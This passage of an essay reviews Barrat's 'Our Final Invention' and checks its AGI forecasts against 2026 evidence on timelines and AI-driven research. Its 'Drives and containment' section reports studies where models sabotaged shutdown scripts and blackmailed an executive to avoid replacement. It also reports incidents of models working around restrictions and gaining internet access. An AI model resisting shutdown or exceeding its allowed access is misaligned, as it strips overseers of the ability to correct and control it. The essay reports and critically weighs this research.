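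Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2013) found another slip, a reference to "Newton's second law of thermodynamics", but said that none of the book's "goofs" invalidated its argument. That seems true of the replicator passage too, because it illustrates only one way people might die, and the rest of the argument doesn't depend on how fast the replicators multiply. But the passage and the Busy Child scenario both assume that growth continues at the same rate until almost the end, whatever happens to the supply of energy and materials.

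The last claim, that extinction is *likely*, is harder to support than each of the others. If each of the first five claims had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, there would be only a 33% chance that all five were true. Their chances would have to average about 87% for all five to be more likely true than not. This calculation is a little unfair to Barrat, because a slow takeoff might also lead to extinction, but he never estimates any of these chances.

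Berke reports a more modest argument from the book, that any nonzero chance of a threat to all of humanity deserves more urgent attention than a common but limited danger, such as a self-driving car injuring a pedestrian. This is a reason to prepare even if extinction is unlikely, but "not zero" is too low a bar because it would justify preparing for almost anything. The chance has to be large enough to compare with other risks.

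### Baum's review and the missing remedies

Seth Baum made that comparison in his *Scientific American* review. He rated a major AI event as much more probable than a major asteroid impact, and observed that NASA gives asteroids at least some attention. He disclosed that he wasn't a neutral reviewer. He knew Barrat personally and had received a free advance copy. The book cites his research, and he was an unpaid adviser to MIRI, which features heavily in the book.

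Baum especially liked the interviews, which he thought gave an insight into the people behind AI "nowhere else to be found". He also welcomed the book as a counterweight to Kurzweil, whose tone he called "dangerously optimistic". But he thought AI might turn out to be less transformative than Barrat expected, although he could not rule out the opposite. He also noted that most AI researchers dismissed the idea of an AI takeover.

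His main complaint was about solutions. He counted only "about half a chapter" on what anyone could do, and called this a regrettable omission. Yet Barrat does discuss quite a few remedies. Reason's *Is Skynet Inevitable?* goes through them:

- Containment, which Barrat expects to fail.
- Friendly AI, which he considers worth pursuing, though most research organisations ignore the problem.
- Omohundro's "scaffolding" of provably safe AIs.
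- Components that stop working by default unless people renew them, so that any runaway improvement would be short.
- Merging with the machines, as Kurzweil hopes. Barrat replies that many people would refuse, and that a separate ASI would arrive first.
- Giving up whole fields of research, as the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed. Barrat thinks this would only drive the work into hiding.

Baum's complaint is therefore fair about the depth of Barrat's discussion of remedies but not about its range, since Barrat describes at least six and rejects half of them. Reason magazine found "no grand proposals" at the end of the book, only Barrat's invitation to join a conversation.

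Scaffolding also conflicts with Barrat's seventh chapter, because it relies on proofs of safety. He writes there that nobody understands what happens inside a neural network between its inputs and its output, so such systems can never be "truly and verifiably 'safe'". He also expects neural networks to play a big part in AGI. If he is right on both counts, scaffolding, one of his most promising remedies, won't work on the machines he thinks people will probably build.

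Renewable components avoid part of this problem because researchers could study a machine's behaviour before letting it continue. Researchers would have to be quick, though, since at one rewrite every 12 minutes, a component that lasted a single day would allow about 117 rewrites and a 32-fold gain in intelligence.

Baum offered two broad options of his own, which were hardly more developed than what he found in Barrat's book. The first was to design safe AI, which he conceded was a massive philosophical and technical challenge. The second was to stop people from building dangerous AI, and he suggested that a ban on high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second, "might not be a bad place to start".

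### The wider reception

Most reviewers treated the book as a serious warning, whether or not they accepted its conclusion. Kirkus Reviews (2013) called it "oddly disturbing" and a thoughtful account of the worries of an alarmed minority. Reason's reviewer, a self-described technological optimist, called it "terrific", but he overstated its thesis by writing that Barrat considers something like Skynet, the murderous defence system in the *Terminator* films, practically inevitable. Barrat's warning applies only if people fail to prepare, and in his first chapter he uses Skynet to illustrate the mistake of expecting machines to hate people.

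Miller (2013) drew the most political conclusion. In his *Washington Post* column, *Artificial intelligence*, he urged President Obama to use the next State of the Union address to set up a commission on the promise and perils of AI. Barrat had told Miller in an interview that everyone he met in the field knew of the risks but nobody spent any time on them. Barrat blamed "normalcy bias", the assumption that what has never happened never will.

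Peter had a different explanation. In his experience, critics who ignored one step of the argument had often thought about another step, rejected it and concluded that the rest didn't matter. That could also explain why so many AGI researchers in Barrat's poll expected a good outcome. A researcher who expects a slow takeoff, for example, has less reason to worry about containment. Peter thought Barrat was "insufficiently curious" about which step each of them rejected.

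Other critics challenged the idea of machine intelligence itself. In the Washington Examiner's *Man vs. Machine*, the reviewer argued that machines have no senses of their own and will always have to borrow their consciousness or drive from humans. This doesn't refute Omohundro, whose chess robot gets its goal from people and needs no consciousness to pursue it. John (2016), a self-described layman, opened *James Barrat's "Our Final Invention"* with the line "Destroying the world may be harder than you have been led to believe." Skeptic magazine said Barrat had interviewed "all the major AI Dystopians", which omits his conversations with Kurzweil and Goertzel.

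None of these critics was an AI researcher who rejected the whole argument. The researchers who, according to Baum, dismissed the idea of an AI takeover are largely missing from the debate about the book. Supporters were much easier to find, and the endorsements the publisher printed include ones from the head of MIRI and a former president of the same organisation under its earlier name. The publisher also quoted Marcus's remark that Barrat makes a strong case for being "at least a little worried", but left out his objection to the drives.

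Elon Musk, the book's most famous supporter, recommended it in August 2014 along with Bostrom's newly published *Superintelligence*, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk* reported. He then tweeted that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence".

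## How the forecasts look in December 2026

Barrat's publisher gave the earliest date for human-level AI, the only one that has passed. "As little as a decade" from the book's publication meant 2023. Millions of people used chatbots that year, but few researchers would have called them AGI. "As little as" gives the soonest date, not the likeliest, so this was hardly a prediction. Barrat's own phrase, "the next decade or two", runs until 2033.

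The poll's first band, which 42% of respondents chose, also has just over three years left, since it runs to the end of 2029. But respondents each used their own definition of AGI, so no event can settle the matter for all of them. Someone who meant a machine that could pass school exams can reasonably say that AGI is already here, while someone who meant a machine that could do every human job may not count the same machine as AGI even in 2029.

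Kurzweil made a more specific forecast, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and one has already passed a short version. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at once. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, judges took it for the person 73% of the time. Someone applying the test strictly would want a longer conversation, such as the hour that the AGI-09 pollsters specified. Kurzweil's forecast still looks likely to come true, although passing the test may not be the sign of human-level intelligence that he took it for.

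In 2013 Kurzweil's date was 2029, and Marcus expected to wait at least twice as long, until 2045 or later. An earlier arrival would prove Marcus wrong, but his forecast can't be confirmed yet. His reasons are much weaker now. In the review, which the Oxford Martin School reposted, he complained that machines still lacked common sense and could not see, understand ordinary language or build other machines. AI systems now handle language and images routinely, and they do much of the programming at the companies that build them.

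### Current timelines

Recent forecasts range from next year to the next century, partly because the forecasters have different milestones in mind. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives one of the earliest dates. In an interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry released in December 2025, he gave "minimal AGI" a 50% chance by 2028. He defines this as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. He expects full AGI, which would cover the whole range of human cognition, including new scientific theories and symphonies, three to six years after minimal AGI. On November 25, 2026, he put the chance of minimal AGI arriving before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before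 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Hassabis has proposed a demanding "Einstein Test" for AGI, in which a system that knew only the physics of 1911 would have to arrive at general relativity.

Forecasters outside the companies give much later dates for harder milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in predicting world events. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human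 labour. It counts AGI as existing when more than half the panel agrees that it does. Barrat and Goertzel had not specified how to settle the question.

In October 2023, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. This sample largely avoids the selection problem of polling a conference devoted to AGI. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"), and others when machines could take over every occupation.

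| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | December 2025 | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| Legg | November 2026 | As above | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% |
| Hassabis | 2026 | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Two to three years |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms top professionals in non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
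| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | As above | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 50% by 2116 |

The experts' date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. If we treat the median answers as one person's, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 40% (0.8 × 0.5). The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). That is halfway between the 50% the experts gave for 2050 and the 75% they gave for 2065, so the unconditional median falls in the late 2050s.

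The 69-year gap between the last two rows is stranger, since an occupation consists of tasks, and Grace and colleagues could not explain it. They also found that respondents asked to name a year for each probability put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those asked to give a probability for each year put it 34 years away. So the wording of a question can matter as much as what respondents know, even in a survey almost fifty times the size of Barrat's.

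The interpolated median of the AGI-11 poll was 25 years away. The 2023 survey's median and the experts' conditional median in 2026 were both 24 years away. These figures fit the "moving horizon" of 15 to 25 years, although the three groups were dating different milestones. But between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' 50% date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer.

Recent experience suggests that the later dates may be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated it most, AI experts less so, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The institute's own panel had a similar experience. In spring 2026, its median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability,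 up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Still, underestimating a software benchmark over a few months doesn't prove that a forecast for 2050 is wrong.

That benchmark comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, then fits a curve relating their times to the model's success rate. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months.

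If that continued, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, or one working year, after another 6.2 doublings, in autumn 2028. The doubling rate seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the rate changed by less than 10%, although a systematic error in those times could more than double or halve the horizons themselves.

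It is less clear how far the trend applies to ordinary work. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR says most jobs are messier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's rate. That would delay the working-year horizon from autumn 2028 to spring 2030, just after the poll's first band ends. The delay could be longer, because Naam found the gap was growing.

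### Self-improvement

AI now does a substantial part of the work of improving AI, as Good and Omohundro expected, though people still run the process. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the AI company Anthropic gave the evaluators access to internal evidence. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. They also saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, which is directly relevant to the Busy Child's constant 3% gains.

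METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the speedup. After reading this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The most bullish forecaster had previously put the chance of it arriving before 2029 at only 50%. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

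*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a public experiment, tested one part of the process by measuring how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. Its eight tasks were open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data. The model being tested described each experiment, and a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried it out and reported the results. Each run had up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best attempt on each task became the standard.

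Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as that standard, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the models' final scores, measured without regard to computing time, kept doubling every 14.6 months. Progress has therefore sped up much more in how quickly the models reach good results than in how good their final results are. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked answers, which much research lacks.

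Models do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that METR had models design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. METR still rated newer models "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below" a year earlier.

This progress is far slower than in Barrat's first chapter, where an AI called the Busy Child becomes a thousand times more intelligent in two days. A thousandfold rise takes about ten doublings, so the Busy Child doubles its intelligence every 4.8 hours. METR's time horizon, doubling every 3.6 months, would take about three years to rise as much, roughly 550 times as long. The three-year estimate assumes a constant doubling time, which an intelligence explosion would shorten.

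Task length is also not the same as intelligence, so a model that can do a thousand-hour task isn't a thousand times as clever as one that can do a one-hour task. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no scale of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does, so nobody can say how much more capable one model is than another. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives an example from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, in which advancing from three-minute to thirty-minute tasks is much easier for a system than advancing from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Barrat's thousandfold figure has the same problem, so the comparison shows only that measured progress takes months and years.

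Many researchers take the intelligence explosion seriously but don't expect it to be that fast. The median respondent to the 2023 survey gave an "even chance" to the argument that technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years if AI did nearly all research. The median estimate of the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions was 10% two years after high-level machine intelligence, but 60% after thirty years.

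### Drives and containment

Researchers can now test Omohundro's drives on machines that understand what a shutdown is, which nobody could do in 2013. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave language models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut down the computer. The models could edit the shutdown script, and OpenAI's o3 sabotaged it in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told o3 to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100.

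Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes a more elaborate test, in which models had access to a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs.

Critics object that such tests are contrived. Anthropic's researchers placed the damaging secret in plain view and left the model few other ways to avoid replacement. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind re-examined the Palisade test and found that the models stopped resisting when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. The models may have been confused about which instruction mattered more. They could also have been imitating stories about threatened machines, which are common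 in their training text.

The blackmail results are harder to dismiss as play-acting. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in about 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in under 7% of those in which it stated that it was a test. These experiments support the modest form of Omohundro's claim, that systems can act to preserve themselves if nobody counteracts the tendency, but not the stronger claim that almost any advanced AI will do so. The change in instructions successfully counteracted the tendency.

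Containment has also failed on a small scale outside such staged scenarios. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The company then suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. That autumn OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

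Both incidents clearly resemble the story of the Busy Child, whose makers also disconnected it. But Barrat's argument was about containing a superintelligence. In these cases the developers noticed the failure and changed their precautions, which they could do because the models were not vastly more capable than the people supervising them. The incidents therefore show that containment is difficult now, but not what would happen with a superintelligence.

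### The route to current AI

Most of the small companies Barrat named were pursuing something different from today's AI. Cycorp entered common-sense knowledge by hand as logical rules. Goertzel's Novamente was building a cognitive architecture, a design that combines separate components for functions such as memory, reasoning and learning. Today's leading systems are large neural networks that learn from large amounts of text and other data, and they acquire most of their abilities without anyone designing a component for each. Of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist when the book came out, but Google did. Barrat was right to suspect Google's ambitions, though his evidence was thin. A few months after the book came out, Google bought DeepMind, a company founded to build AGI.

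Barrat also deserves credit for predicting that neural networks, which he called impossible to verify as safe, would play a large part in AGI. That prediction has held up better than his list of companies.

### What Barrat and his sources say now

*Our Final Invention* was reissued in 2023 with a new preface by Barrat. In its description on Boost Insights, the publisher says the book "predicted much" of the "intelligence explosion" then under way. This stretches the term, because Good meant machines that design better machines. AI products were spreading quickly in 2023, but people were still designing them.

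Barrat's second book on the subject, *The Intelligence Explosion: When AI Beats Humans at Everything*, came out on September 16, 2025. It applies the earlier argument to generative AI (systems that produce text and images) and to the race between OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The superintelligence he imagines is now a million times more intelligent than a human, up from a thousand times in the first book. In 2013 he thought extinction was likely unless people prepared, but he now writes that he doesn't "think we're going to make it".

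Reviewers disagreed about whether Barrat had justified that conclusion. Publishers Weekly objected that *The Intelligence Explosion* included few alternative perspectives and said it "frightens more than it convinces". Peter had made a similar complaint in 2014, that Barrat was not curious enough about why AGI researchers disagreed with him. Kirkus Reviews called the new book "gripping", praised its notes, and pointed out that Barrat acknowledges the benefits of AI for medicine, robotics and science.

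Yudkowsky has become more pessimistic too. On the day Barrat's second book appeared, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the head of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. In 2010 Yudkowsky and his colleagues hoped to make an intelligence explosion go well, but he now wants governments to prevent one, at least until people understand how to control the result.

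Goertzel rejected that book's argument in an essay of October 2025. He argues that an AGI's values will depend on how people build and teach it, and he still prefers an open, decentralised project to a race between large companies. In 2024 he thought human-level AGI could plausibly arrive between 2027 and 2032. He doubts that language models alone will produce it and is still developing a successor to OpenCog. Kurzweil has changed his mind least. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he kept his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity, and still expected people to merge with machines.
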